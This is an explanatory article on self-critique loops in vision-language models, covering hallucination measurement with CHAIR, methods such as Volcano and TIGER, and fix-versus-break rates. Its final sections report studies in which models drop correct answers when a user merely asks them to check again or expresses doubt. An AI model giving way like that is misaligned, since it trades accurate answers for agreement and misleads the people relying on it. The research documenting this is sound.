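# Self-critique in vision-language models: checking captions and answers against the image

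## How a model checks its own caption against an image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. Given a photograph, it can write a caption or answer a question about it. The output sometimes contains a hallucination, which is a statement that the image does not support, such as a mention of a fork on a table that has none. One simple remedy is to give the output and the image back to the model, ask it to criticize the output, and then ask for a corrected version. This is called a critique-and-refine loop, and how well it works depends a good deal on how the model processes images.

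### From pixels to words

Most open vision-language models have three parts. The first, a vision encoder, is a neural network trained on pictures. It cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. The second, a small connecting network, converts those vectors to the size the language model uses for its words. In LLaVA, the early open model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, this network was a single matrix. The third part, the language model, receives the converted vectors, called image tokens, and handles them much as it handles text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the image tokens in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL as entering the context "like the embedding of any other token".

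The image is compressed before it reaches the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages them down to 256 image tokens. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. The formulas in *VTCBench* (2025) give 784 tokens for an image of the same size in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in Qwen2.5-VL. A small object or a line of fine print may share its vector with everything around it, and if the encoder failed to record a detail, the language model cannot recover it by reasoning for longer.

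The language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *GP-VLS* (2024), a paper on a model for surgical images, gives the standard formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$p(Y \mid X, I) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid X, I, y_{<i})$$

Here X is the image, I is the instruction, Y is a text of L tokens, and $y_{<i}$ is the text before token i. Each new token depends on both the image and the text already written, and the formula doesn't fix how much weight either one gets.

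A false word in a caption becomes part of the input for the next word. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in older captioning systems. They compared a captioner called TopDown with a copy barred from naming absent objects. After TopDown named an absent object, the rest of its sentence differed from the copy's 47.3 percent of the time. One absent object could also lead to another, as when TopDown mentioned a nonexistent cat and then a nonexistent chair.

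In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 on 500 photographs and found that the models mentioned absent objects more often towards the end of a response. Length itself did not seem to be the cause, because the hallucinations came earlier when they cropped the image to about a third of its area or put two sentences of description into the prompt. They propose that the model runs out of things it can recognise but keeps writing because the description needs more to sound complete.

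### Two sources of false statements

A caption can be wrong because the model misreads the image. Even when the image is clear, the model can make mistakes because of a language prior, which is its expectation, learned from text, of which words usually go together.

To test whether a captioner's mistakes came from misreading the image or from relying on likely word sequences, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. They then checked which model shared the captioner's mistakes. One captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a plate with no fork. The image-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, but the language-only model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". In general, the captioners that hallucinated more made mistakes that looked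 like the language model's.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found the same habit in mPLUG-Owl, LLaVA, MultiModal-GPT and MiniGPT-4. They used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have labelled the objects. In pictures with a dining table, more than half of the objects these models invented were among the ten that most often appear with a dining table in COCO.

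Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Prompts Override Vision*. They asked four small open models whether an object was in the picture, using an object that was present, a random absent one, and an absent one that would have suited the scene (a baseball cap at a baseball game). With objects drawn from COCO's labels, accuracy on the first two kinds averaged between about 92 and 96 percent, depending on the model. On the plausible absent objects, it fell to 86.8 percent for Qwen2-VL-7B, the best of the four, and to 54.6 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the worst. Generally poor vision can't easily explain this gap, but some of it may still be visual, because other things at a baseball game can look like caps.

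*FADE* (2026) suggests how this might happen inside a model. Attention layers, which gather information from the image, pushed towards the right answer even when the final answer was wrong, but some later layers pushed harder against it. This is weak evidence at best, because the sample had 50 answers and only ten were wrong.

For colours and materials, however, *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) found that the signal from the real image explained individual false answers better than the model's prior did. It measured how far a model leaned towards "yes" with the real image and again with a blank grey one, which leaves only the prior. The prior helped predict which colour words caused errors, but it was unrelated to the error rate for materials. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) reports a hand inspection of 200 hallucinations that attributed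 about 16 percent to perception, 20 percent to reasoning that had drifted from the evidence and 10 percent to both. More than half remained unexplained.

The distinction still matters for self-checking, because a second look should help more with prior-driven errors than with encoder errors. The encoder is fixed, so it produces the same image tokens whenever it receives the same image at the same resolution. If it represented a dog as a fox when the model wrote the caption, it will most likely do so again when the model checks it. With a prior-driven error, the image tokens already contain evidence against the false word. The model chose that word partly because of the surrounding sentence, and a fresh question can remove that influence.

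In an example from *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen2.5-Omni was asked for a free description of a person wakeboarding. It wrote that the tow rope ran to a boat, though no boat was visible. When asked instead to list short, separate facts, it wrote that the rope came from an unseen source. Across pairs of objects that often appear together, listing facts cut this kind of error by a factor of about 2.6.

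Asking a model a fresh question makes its hallucinations easier to catch, but catching them is still difficult. Zheng and colleagues gave three models five different prompts for each image, and about 70 percent of the hallucinated mentions concerned objects that came up under more than one prompt. Khayatan and colleagues asked their models yes-or-no questions with no caption before them, and the models still accepted plausible objects that were not in the image.

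### The loop in symbols

Zhao and colleagues write the loop as repeated calls to one model Φ, with a different prompt P for each job:

$$Y_0 = \Phi(P_{\text{gen}}, X)$$
$$F_t = \Phi(P_{\text{fb}}, X, Y_t)$$
$$Y_{t+1} = \Phi(P_{\text{refine}}, X, Y_t, F_t)$$

The model writes a first output $Y_0$ from the image $X$. It then writes feedback $F_0$ from $X$ and $Y_0$, and a revised output $Y_1$ from $X$, $Y_0$ and $F_0$. In the wakeboarding case, $Y_0$ mentions a boat. If the feedback is useful, the model would note in $F_0$ that no boat is in view and leave it out of $Y_1$. The process can stop there or repeat.

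Feedback can be a written critique, a decision on whether a given statement or answer is correct, or a score for the whole output. A model that makes such a decision is called a verifier, and one that gives a score is called a judge. Either may be the same model that wrote the caption.

The weak point is the second line, where the critic receives $Y_t$ together with the image. A false claim in the caption can affect how the critic interprets the image, and the feedback may then endorse the claim. Zhao and colleagues set out to avoid this by having the model list facts from the image before any caption exists. Another result from Khayatan and colleagues makes the worry plausible. Qwen2-VL-7B was right 86.8 percent of the time when they asked whether the plausible absent object was there, but when the question assumed it was present (what logo is on the baseball cap?), the model rejected the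 assumption only 59.3 percent of the time. A request to criticise a caption that mentions a cap probably falls somewhere between those two questions.

### Where the idea came from

The loop started with text-only models. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, with no extra training. Scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks. GPT-4's share of preferred dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6 percent, but its mathematics score barely changed, from 92.9 to 93.1. For 94 percent of the maths answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, so the rewriting step had no criticism to act on.

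In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model relies only on its own abilities, with no feedback from people, tools, other models or the correct answer. An object detector that reports "no boat" would count as outside help. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5 percent at first, 91.5 after one round of intrinsic self-correction and 89.0 after two. Several earlier successes had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help GPT-4 rose to 97.5 percent, but a user who already has the correct answers has little need for the model. The researchers concluded that the models could not tell whether their own reasoning was right.

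More recent work has narrowed the claim but not overturned it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but simple to check. A second pass removed about 66 percent of the errors on average, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score rose from 97 to 100 percent. On expert exam questions, which have no such check, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about one point.

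Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, followed individual answers through revision in 29 open models, and his accounting is useful for images too. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the break rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a is the accuracy before revision, the change is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\cdot \text{fix rate} - a\cdot \text{break rate}$$

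On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had a fix rate of 35.0 percent and a break rate of 19.1 percent. It gained about 25 points because its starting accuracy was only 17.4 percent. A model with the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 90 percent would lose almost 14 points. Zhang also found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test. BoolQ is perhaps the closest text-only comparison to answering a question about an image, since the model is given the evidence in a passage and does not have to derive it.

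By July 2026, most builders had stopped relying on a model's critique alone. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that almost every new system for refining outputs ties its critique to some outside signal.

Images change this dispute because a caption makes claims about something that stays in the input at every step of the loop, whereas a model that rereads its own algebra has nothing new to consult. Captioning resembles the logic puzzles in that respect, but checking a solution against a formula is exact. The critic receives the image only as image tokens from the same encoder that served the writer, so it may misread the image in the same way. The critic may also fail to use the image at all. Grounding is the dependence of a statement or a verdict on what the image shows, and a fluent critique can have very little of it.

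### Counting absent objects with CHAIR

The usual measure of hallucination in captions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

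If a caption names five objects and one of them is not in the picture, its object-level score is 1/5. If four captions out of ten contain at least one absent object, the caption-level score is 4/10. Lower scores are better, and papers usually report both as percentages.

To compute a caption's CHAIR score, a program finds words that match 80 COCO object types, using a list of synonyms ("player" counts as "person"), and compares them with the objects that human annotators outlined or mentioned in their own captions of the image. The score doesn't change if the caption invents an object outside the 80 types, such as a lamp post, gets the colour of a car wrong, or describes three trucks instead of two.

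Caption length can also make CHAIR scores misleading. Rohrbach and colleagues saw no obvious link between length and score, but their captions averaged nine words. Li and colleagues tested newer models on two instructions that mean nearly the same thing, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second instruction, LLaVA's average caption length rose from 64.3 to 90.7 and its caption-level score, where lower is better, rose from 32.7 to 62.7 percent. mPLUG-Owl's length rose from 35.8 to 98.5 and its score from 25.4 to 76.8 percent. mPLUG-Owl therefore looked better than LLaVA under the first instruction and worse under the second, so CHAIR scores from different prompts cannot be compared. Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a steadier alternative that replaces the caption with yes-or-no questions about single objects. However, the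 survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that no single measure has become standard.

Careful studies now compare methods under the same conditions. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), for example, uses the same 500 COCO images and prompt for every method and limits captions to 512 tokens. It also reports average caption length and object recall, the share of objects in the images that the captions mention. Recall matters especially for revised captions, because a model can lower its CHAIR score just by deleting sentences.

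## Experiments that revise captions and count the errors

The simplest way to test a critique-and-refine loop is to run it on many images and count the hallucinations before and after. Volcano (2023) and TIGER (2026) produce the critique differently. In Volcano, the model reads the image and its own answer together and writes a free-form critique. In TIGER, the model lists the facts in the image and the facts in the caption separately, and a program compares the two lists.

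### Volcano: critique, revise, decide

Lee, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Volcano*, trained a single model to answer a question about an image, criticise its answer, rewrite it and choose between the two versions. The model sees the old and new answers as options A and B, in random order. The cycle repeats for up to three rounds but stops early if the model picks the old answer. The prompts are very short. The critique prompt is "Generate the feedback given initial answer referring to question and image."

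The training examples came from GPT-3.5. It could not take images at the time, so it used a list of the objects in each picture, some captions and the reference answer to write critiques of another model's answers. The target for each revision was the reference answer. Lee and colleagues used these examples to fine-tune the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5.

The Volcano paper tested its models on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions about images. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 5, and anything below 3 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate was 55 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 49 percent for the 7B Volcano. For the larger versions, it was 52 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and 48 percent for Volcano. On POPE, a yes-or-no test for single objects, Volcano's accuracy was about two points higher at both sizes.

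About half of this improvement came from the training rather than the loop, since the 7B Volcano's first answers, before any revision, already had a rate of 52 percent. When Lee and colleagues let the model revise but removed the final choice, so that every revision stood, the rate rose to 56 percent, slightly worse than LLaVA-1.5 with no loop at all. Only the full cycle reached 49 percent. One percentage point is about one question here, so these are gaps of three or four questions, and I would not rely on any of them alone. Still, they fit what Huang and colleagues found for text, where models rewrote answers they should have left alone.

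Lee and colleagues also examined the model's attention. The 7B model attended to the image more strongly, and to more of it, while writing a critique than while writing its first answer. In one example, the first answer called a pot red. The pot was silver and full of red berries, and the critique got this right even though the wrong answer was in the model's input. The researchers examined only cases in which the revision was chosen over the first answer, so the analysis doesn't show how the model attends when a critique goes wrong.

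### Why a caption might mislead its critic

Zhao and colleagues distrust having the critic read the caption and image together because, they argue, a false claim in the critic's input can activate the same language prior that produced it. Their paper, now named after their method, *TIGER*, was previously titled *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*.

Part of their evidence is the 2.6-fold gap between free description and listed facts, as in the example of the wakeboarder with the invented boat. They collected 1,000 COCO photographs that each show one thing without its usual companion, such as water without a boat, a kitchen without a knife, or a beach without an umbrella. They report the gap for four of these pairs, and it appeared in all four. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) gives an example of a similar gap in LLaVA-1.5, which put an invented detail into a long caption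 and then denied it when asked a short yes-or-no question.

This result supports listing facts as a way of reading an image, but it compares two ways of writing, while the claim is about criticism. Zhao and colleagues tested criticism more directly by counting how often the feedback on these 1,000 images mentioned the absent companion. Ordinary joint feedback mentioned it for 5.0 percent of images, feedback written from two separately extracted lists for 4.0 percent, and TIGER's own feedback for 2.0 percent.

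The count is a simple word match, so a critique that correctly objects "there is no boat" scores the same as one that accepts the boat. TIGER's feedback consists of claims flagged for rechecking, so a mention there would usually be a success. TIGER also passes on only a few claims per round, so the word has fewer chances to appear. The figures are compatible with a biased critic but don't establish that the critic is biased.

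A rival explanation is the "blind spot" in earlier work that *ESC* (2026) describes, in which models correct errors that someone else presents to them but struggle with their own. On that account, the difficulty would come from the model having made the claim itself, and just reading a false claim beside the image would do less harm.

### TIGER step by step

In TIGER (Traceable Inference with Graph-based Evidence Routing), the model is prompted once, before it writes any caption, to list what the image shows as 8 to 20 triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (man, wearing, red shirt). It then describes the image in the ordinary way and, in response to another prompt, breaks that description into triples of the same form.

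From here a program takes over. A small text encoder compares a claim f from the caption with a fact g from the image, field by field. This gives three similarities between 0 and 1: $\sigma_s$ for the subjects, $\sigma_p$ for the predicates and $\sigma_o$ for the objects. Their average says how well the two triples match, and the claim's basic support is its best match anywhere in the image list:

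$$s_0(f) = \max_g \tfrac{1}{3}(\sigma_s + \sigma_p + \sigma_o)$$

The image list will have gaps, so a claim can also get support from other claims about the same thing. A neighbouring claim contributes 0.7 of its own support, a claim two links away contributes 0.49, and claims more than three links away contribute nothing. The support score s(f) is the largest value available. This protects true details that are missing from the image list, but it can also raise the score of a false detail about a real object.

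The conflict score looks for a fact that has the same topic and a different conclusion:

$$c(f) = \max_g \tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_s + \sigma_p)(1 - \sigma_o)$$

The risk combines the two:

$$r(f) = (1 - s(f)) + \lambda\, c(f)$$

In the caption experiments, the weight λ is 0.5 and the program flags the riskiest fifth of the claims (α = 0.2), rounding up to a whole number. The model then receives the image, the caption and the flagged claims, with instructions to correct any flagged claim that contradicts the image, keep any that the image supports, and remove any that it can neither verify nor replace. The process repeats on the new caption for up to five rounds, stopping early if the highest risk drops below 0.3.

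Suppose the photograph shows two trucks and the caption says three. The caption yields (trucks, count, 3) and the image list contains (trucks, count, 2). The subjects and predicates match perfectly, and suppose the encoder gives "3" and "2" a similarity of 0.4 (a made-up figure). For this pair alone, the support is (1 + 1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.8 and the conflict is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the risk is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The true claim that there are trucks gives support of at most 0.7, so the support stays at 0.8. In a caption with ten claims, the program sends back the two riskiest. If the count is one of them, the model can check the image again and write "two trucks".

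The risk scores depend heavily on that encoder. If it gave "3" and "2" a similarity of 0.8, the same calculation would give a risk of 0.17, and the false count would look safe. The conflict formula can also flag true claims. If the image list holds both (truck, is, red) and (truck, is, large), a caption that correctly calls the truck red matches the first fact exactly but conflicts with the second, because the subject and predicate agree and the objects differ. If "red" and "large" have a similarity of 0.2, the true claim gets a risk of 0.4, not far below the false count's. The model can still keep the claim after looking again, but the flag has used up part of the budget.

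The separation also ends at the repair step, where the model again receives the image and the flawed caption together. TIGER relies on the flag to make the model less likely to accept the claim.

### How far repetition can go

Let $R^{(t)}$ be the sum of all the claims' risks after t rounds. Zhao and colleagues prove that after T rounds

$$\mathbb{E}[R^{(T)}] \le (1-\alpha\varepsilon)^T R^{(0)} + \frac{\beta+\xi}{\alpha\varepsilon}$$

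The proof needs four assumptions:

- The number of claims in the caption stays below some fixed maximum.
- Repair lowers the expected risk of each flagged claim by at least a share ε.
- Each round of edits adds at most β, on average, to the risk in the rest of the caption.
- Errors in extracting the new caption's claims add at most ξ per round, on average.

The flagged claims are the riskiest share α, so they hold at least α of the total risk, and one round removes at least αε of that risk. The same round can add up to β + ξ. As the total shrinks, each round removes less, but the most it can add stays the same. The second term of the bound is the level at which the two balance, and more rounds cannot push the guarantee below it.

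If α = 0.2 and repair halves the risk of each flagged claim, then αε = 0.1. After five rounds, the first term is still 59 percent of the starting risk. The floor is ten times the damage per round. If each round adds 0.1, the floor is 1.0, which equals two false truck counts at the risk worked out above.

The guarantee is modest, and the second assumption comes close to assuming that the method works. The bound also concerns TIGER's own risk score, which measures agreement with a list that the same model wrote. If the vision encoder represented a dog as a fox, the list and the caption may both contain "fox", and the false claim would then count as fully supported.

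### The comparison on captions

Zhao and colleagues set up the competing methods as well as their own, but they ran all of them on the same models and images. Besides Volcano, the competing methods included Woodpecker, which checks a caption with an object detector, and DeGF, which generates a picture from the caption and uses it to adjust the model's word choices.

Their "Volcano" differs considerably from the original. They gave critique and revision prompts to models without Volcano's training, and they left out the final choice between old and new answers, although Lee and colleagues' own model did worse without that step. Their critique prompt is also longer than the one Lee and colleagues print. The results are therefore weak evidence about Volcano as designed, but they are some evidence of what happens when someone simply prompts an existing model to criticise itself.

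The table gives the percentage of COCO captions that mention at least one object that is not in the image (caption-level CHAIR). "Plain loop" is Zhao and colleagues' own basic version of joint feedback and revision.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No revision | 7.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Plain loop | 8.0 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 10.5 |
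| Volcano prompts | 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Woodpecker | 10.0 | 8.0 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| DeGF | 6.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| TIGER | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the other main model, the rate fell from 6.0 percent without revision to 4.0 with the Volcano prompts and 3.0 with TIGER. TIGER had the lowest caption-level rate on all five models. Some of its leads are tiny, such as 1.0 against Woodpecker's 1.1 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and most of the figures have a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 point across three random seeds. The lead on GPT-5.5 is the most convincing. DeGF's figures for the three commercial models may be less reliable, because the method needs the model's scores for every candidate token and commercial services seldom supply them in full.

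The methods rank slightly differently on object-level CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it fell from 6.9 percent to 3.3 with DeGF, 3.5 with TIGER and 4.2 with the Volcano prompts, but only to 6.7 with Woodpecker.

The gaps are smaller on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark with its own object labels. On its version of CHAIR, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 5.0 without revision, 5.0 with DeGF and 4.3 with TIGER, compared with 4.8 for the best competing method of any kind. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the scores were 8.4 for DeGF, 8.2 for the Volcano prompts, 7.9 for Woodpecker and 7.4 for TIGER.

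Self-correction can amplify hallucination, as in the old title, but these experiments don't show that it usually does. The plain loop raised the hallucination rate by one point on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which is about the size of the noise, and by 2.5 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, a clearer change. The rate did not change on GPT-5.5 and fell by almost half on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Volcano prompts never raised the caption-level rate, although they raised the object-level rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 3.6 to 4.6 percent. The largest increase from any revision method came from Woodpecker on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but Woodpecker relies on an outside detector.

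Some of these increases may be partly due to longer captions. For Woodpecker on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and the plain loop on Claude Haiku 4.5, the caption-level rate rose while the object-level rate hardly moved. Captions that name more objects would produce this pattern, since each extra object is another chance for the caption to count as faulty. Longer captions may also explain why GPT-5.5 looks worse than two open 7-billion-parameter models before any revision.

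CHAIR also misses many of the errors TIGER is meant to correct, such as the false truck count. MMHal-Bench includes questions about counts and attributes, but Zhao and colleagues scored the answers with BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference, rather than with GPT-4. TIGER raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score from 0.703 to 0.756, and the Volcano prompts raised it to 0.742. TIGER improved scores on six of the eight kinds of question but slightly lowered them on attributes and counting. The original Volcano also did worse on counting, where its GPT-4 score fell from 2.5 to 1.75 in the 7B model and from 2.33 to 1.67 in the 13B model. These drops could be chance, since there are only about a dozen questions of each kind, but it would be disappointing if the loop couldn't correct counts.

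### Which parts help, and what they cost

If a biased critic is the main problem, separating the two readings should bring most of the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tested this with an intermediate version that extracts the two lists separately but then has the model write ordinary feedback from them, without risk scores. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this only brought hallucination back to the level of the unrevised captions, and the improvement beyond that came from ranking. The pattern was similar on GPT-5.5, where the rate fell from 12.0 percent with the plain loop to 10.0 with separate lists and 5.0 with ranking. On Claude Haiku 4.5, however, separate lists alone cut the rate from 10.5 to 5.1 percent, and ranking added almost nothing. The evidence for a biased critic is therefore much stronger on that model than on the one Zhao and colleagues used for most of their argument.

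An ablation on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B removed pieces of TIGER one at a time. Ignoring conflict gave a caption-level error rate of 5.8 percent, and preventing claims from borrowing support gave 6.3 percent. Giving the model the image facts and asking for one complete rewrite gave 6.5 percent, only slightly better than the 7.0 percent without revision. Having the model reconsider a few particular claims seems to matter.

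The accuracy of the image list seems to matter less. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 30 percent of its facts, the rate rose only from 5.0 to 5.4 percent. When they added the same share of facts from other photographs, it rose to 5.3 percent. They interpret this as robustness, which is reasonable because the model consults the image again during repair. But it could also mean that rechecking almost any small set of claims would help. A control run with randomly chosen claims would separate the two explanations.

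Most of the improvement comes in the first few rounds. TIGER lowered the error rate of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to 5.5 percent after three rounds and 5.0 percent after five. A version that stopped when the average risk no longer fell used a mean of 2.7 rounds and reached 6.0 percent. In a test on audio captions, seven rounds gave worse results than five. The original Volcano's error rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 51 percent after one round to 49 percent after three.

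A plain caption took 38.5 seconds in Zhao and colleagues' set-up. TIGER took 133 seconds with three rounds and 199 with five, compared with 230 for the Volcano prompts and 246 for Woodpecker. Lee and colleagues found that their trained model added much less time, taking 5.8 seconds compared with 2.7 for LLaVA-1.5, perhaps because it can stop as soon as it selects the old answer.

### Whether true details survive

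TIGER's repair prompt allows deletion, which can make a caption more accurate just by removing content. Zhao and colleagues argue that this does not explain TIGER's gains, because BERTScore against human captions rose on all five models (from 0.588 to 0.643 on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, for example). This supports their argument somewhat, but the human captions in COCO are short and the models had been asked to describe each image in detail, so cutting a long description could bring it closer to the reference. Object recall would test this more directly, but they do not measure it on COCO.

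They also sorted the claims in the captions into correct and wrong ones, using facts extracted from five human captions of each image. By this measure, TIGER's revised captions had more correct facts than the unrevised ones, including some missing from its own image list, and TIGER removed many wrong facts. But a claim counts as correct if its similarity to some reference fact is at least 0.55, and two triples with the same subject and predicate score at least 0.67 whatever their objects are. "The car is red" would therefore pass as correct when the reference fact is "the car is blue". The test can detect an invented object, but it is nearly useless for colours and counts. It can also count a true detail as wrong if none of the five people mentioned it.

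The only result that includes recall comes from a different task, in which Qwen2.5-Omni-7B wrote situation reports on five disasters, using text streams and six images for each. With TIGER, average precision rose from 0.65 to 0.96 and recall from 0.60 to 0.65, but most of the evidence was text.

Other papers also try to keep revision from removing correct detail. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), which uses self-corrected captions as training data for LLaVA-1.5, warns that these captions may become monotonous or lack visual detail. It therefore includes a further step in which the model adds details from the image but may not mention any object it has already identified as a hallucination. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) describes an optional critic that receives the image, the original response and the rewrite, and is instructed to look for "removed correct details", excessive edits and remaining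 hallucinations. The paper's judged experiments did not use this critic, so its effect on lost detail remains unmeasured.

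## Answers before and after a request to check again

Questions with one right answer are easier to score than revised captions, which can change many details at once. The model answers, a user asks it to check, and it answers again without being given any new information. Both answers can be marked right or wrong.

### Why a good model has more to lose

By Zhang's formula, revision changes accuracy by (1 − p)f − pb, where p is the starting accuracy, f the fix rate and b the break rate. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then fixes 30 percent of its wrong answers and breaks 10 percent of its right ones. It gains 6 answers and loses 8, so accuracy falls to 78 percent. The fix rate was three times the break rate, but there were four times as many right answers to break. Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − p)f is greater than pb, which rearranges to

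$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fix rate must exceed the break rate at a starting accuracy of 50 percent. It must be more than 4 times the break rate at 80 percent, 9 times at 90 percent and 19 times at 95 percent. (The VISCO benchmark's "correction gain" is a related measure.)

If f and b stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches f/(f + b) with repeated checking, wherever it started. In the example, that limit is 75 percent, and accuracy falls from 80 to 78 to 76.8 percent over two rounds.

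A request to check again can lower accuracy by making a model switch answers at random. On a question with four options, a random switch always makes a right answer wrong, but it makes a wrong answer right only a third of the time. The ratio f/b is then 1/3, and accuracy falls for any model that was scoring above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

### Four ways of asking, three small models

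*Self-Correction is More than Refinement* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports this experiment on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It used six multiple-choice tests, with 765 questions from RealWorldQA and 500 from each of the others. After the first answer, the model received one of four prompts. The first told it to review the answer and "find problems". The second asked whether it had missed any details, the third whether it had understood the context of the scene, and the fourth whether it had left out or misread anything in the scene as a whole. All four ended by telling the model to improve its answer.

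The table averages accuracy over the six tests, in percent.

| Model | First answer | Find problems | Missed details | Context | Whole scene |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 63.7 | 52.9 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 51.6 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2-7B | 63.4 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.1 | 39.9 | 42.1 | 28.1 | 38.5 |

Accuracy fell in 70 of the 72 combinations of model, prompt and test. In the other two, MiniCPM rose from 66.8 to 69.8 percent on SEEDBench with the whole-scene prompt, and InternLM rose by 0.6 points on MMStar with the missed-details prompt. Some of LLaVA's losses seem too large to come from ordinary mistakes. With the context prompt, its accuracy on MMT-Bench fell from 36 to 12 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so many of its second answers may not have named an option at all.

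More rounds of checking didn't help MiniCPM. On SEEDBench, its gain was gone by the second round, and its accuracy after three rounds was 64.0 percent. On RealWorldQA, its accuracy fell from 61.7 percent to 48.5 percent after one round and 39.2 percent after two, then rose to 42.6 percent after three.

He and colleagues also sorted the answers of MiniCPM and InternLM on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and found that the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The fall in accuracy already implies this, and the finding gives little information about the rate of either change. But InternLM's accuracy fell from 78.2 to 62.6 percent with the missed-details prompt, so it must have changed about a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, or more if it also corrected some wrong ones.

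Some correct answers became wrong for reasons unrelated to reading the image. MiniCPM correctly classed a horse as an endotherm, an animal that regulates its own body temperature, but when asked to check for missed details, it answered that horses are cold-blooded. Some corrected answers came with wrong details or faulty reasoning. InternLM corrected a count of chairs from two to three but got their colours wrong, and another model correctly answered that a platform was not crowded but gave a "Do not board" sign as the reason. A fix rate counts these answers as corrections.

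He and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure:

- The models cannot reliably judge whether an answer is correct, and having to combine an image with text makes this harder.
- They are sensitive to the wording of the prompt.
- They have nothing outside themselves, such as a correct answer or another model's feedback, to steer the revision.

The second explanation is true of LLaVA, whose average varied by 14 points between prompts. However, no prompt gave a better average than leaving the answer unchanged, so wording seems to explain the size of a model's loss better than why there was a loss at all. The first and third explanations fit the results, but so does a simpler one. An instruction to improve an answer implies that something is wrong with it, and a model that has learned to follow instructions may change the answer as a result. The experiment did not include a neutral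 request for comparison.

### Right answers that give way

Park and Kim (2026), in *PRISM-VLM*, come closer to that comparison. They tested 42 compact models, meaning open models of up to 10 billion parameters and the cheap tiers of commercial ones, released between March 2024 and April 2026. The questions came from 15 public benchmarks. Whenever a model's first answer was right, they counted whether it survived three further messages:

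1. A mild request to look again, such as "Please re-examine the image and confirm your answer."
2. An expression of doubt, such as "Are you sure? It looks incorrect to me."
3. A specific wrong answer, attributed to other people.

GPT-5 wrote the wrong answers and judged whether the model had changed its answer. The dialogue stopped at the first change, and switching to "I don't know" counted as a change.

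Averaged over the models, 20.0 percent of all the right answers changed after the mild request, 15.8 percent after the expression of doubt and 17.7 percent after the false suggestion. Fewer unchanged answers remained at each step. Of those remaining, about 20 percent changed after the first message, 20 percent after the second and 28 percent after the third. The answers that remained for the later messages were also harder to change, because the less stable ones had already changed.

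A polite request with no hint of error had a break rate of about 20 percent. For a model that starts at 60 percent accuracy, the middle of the range here, the fix rate would have to exceed about 30 percent for overall accuracy to improve. Park and Kim did not measure fix rates, so their results don't show whether these models would become more or less accurate overall.

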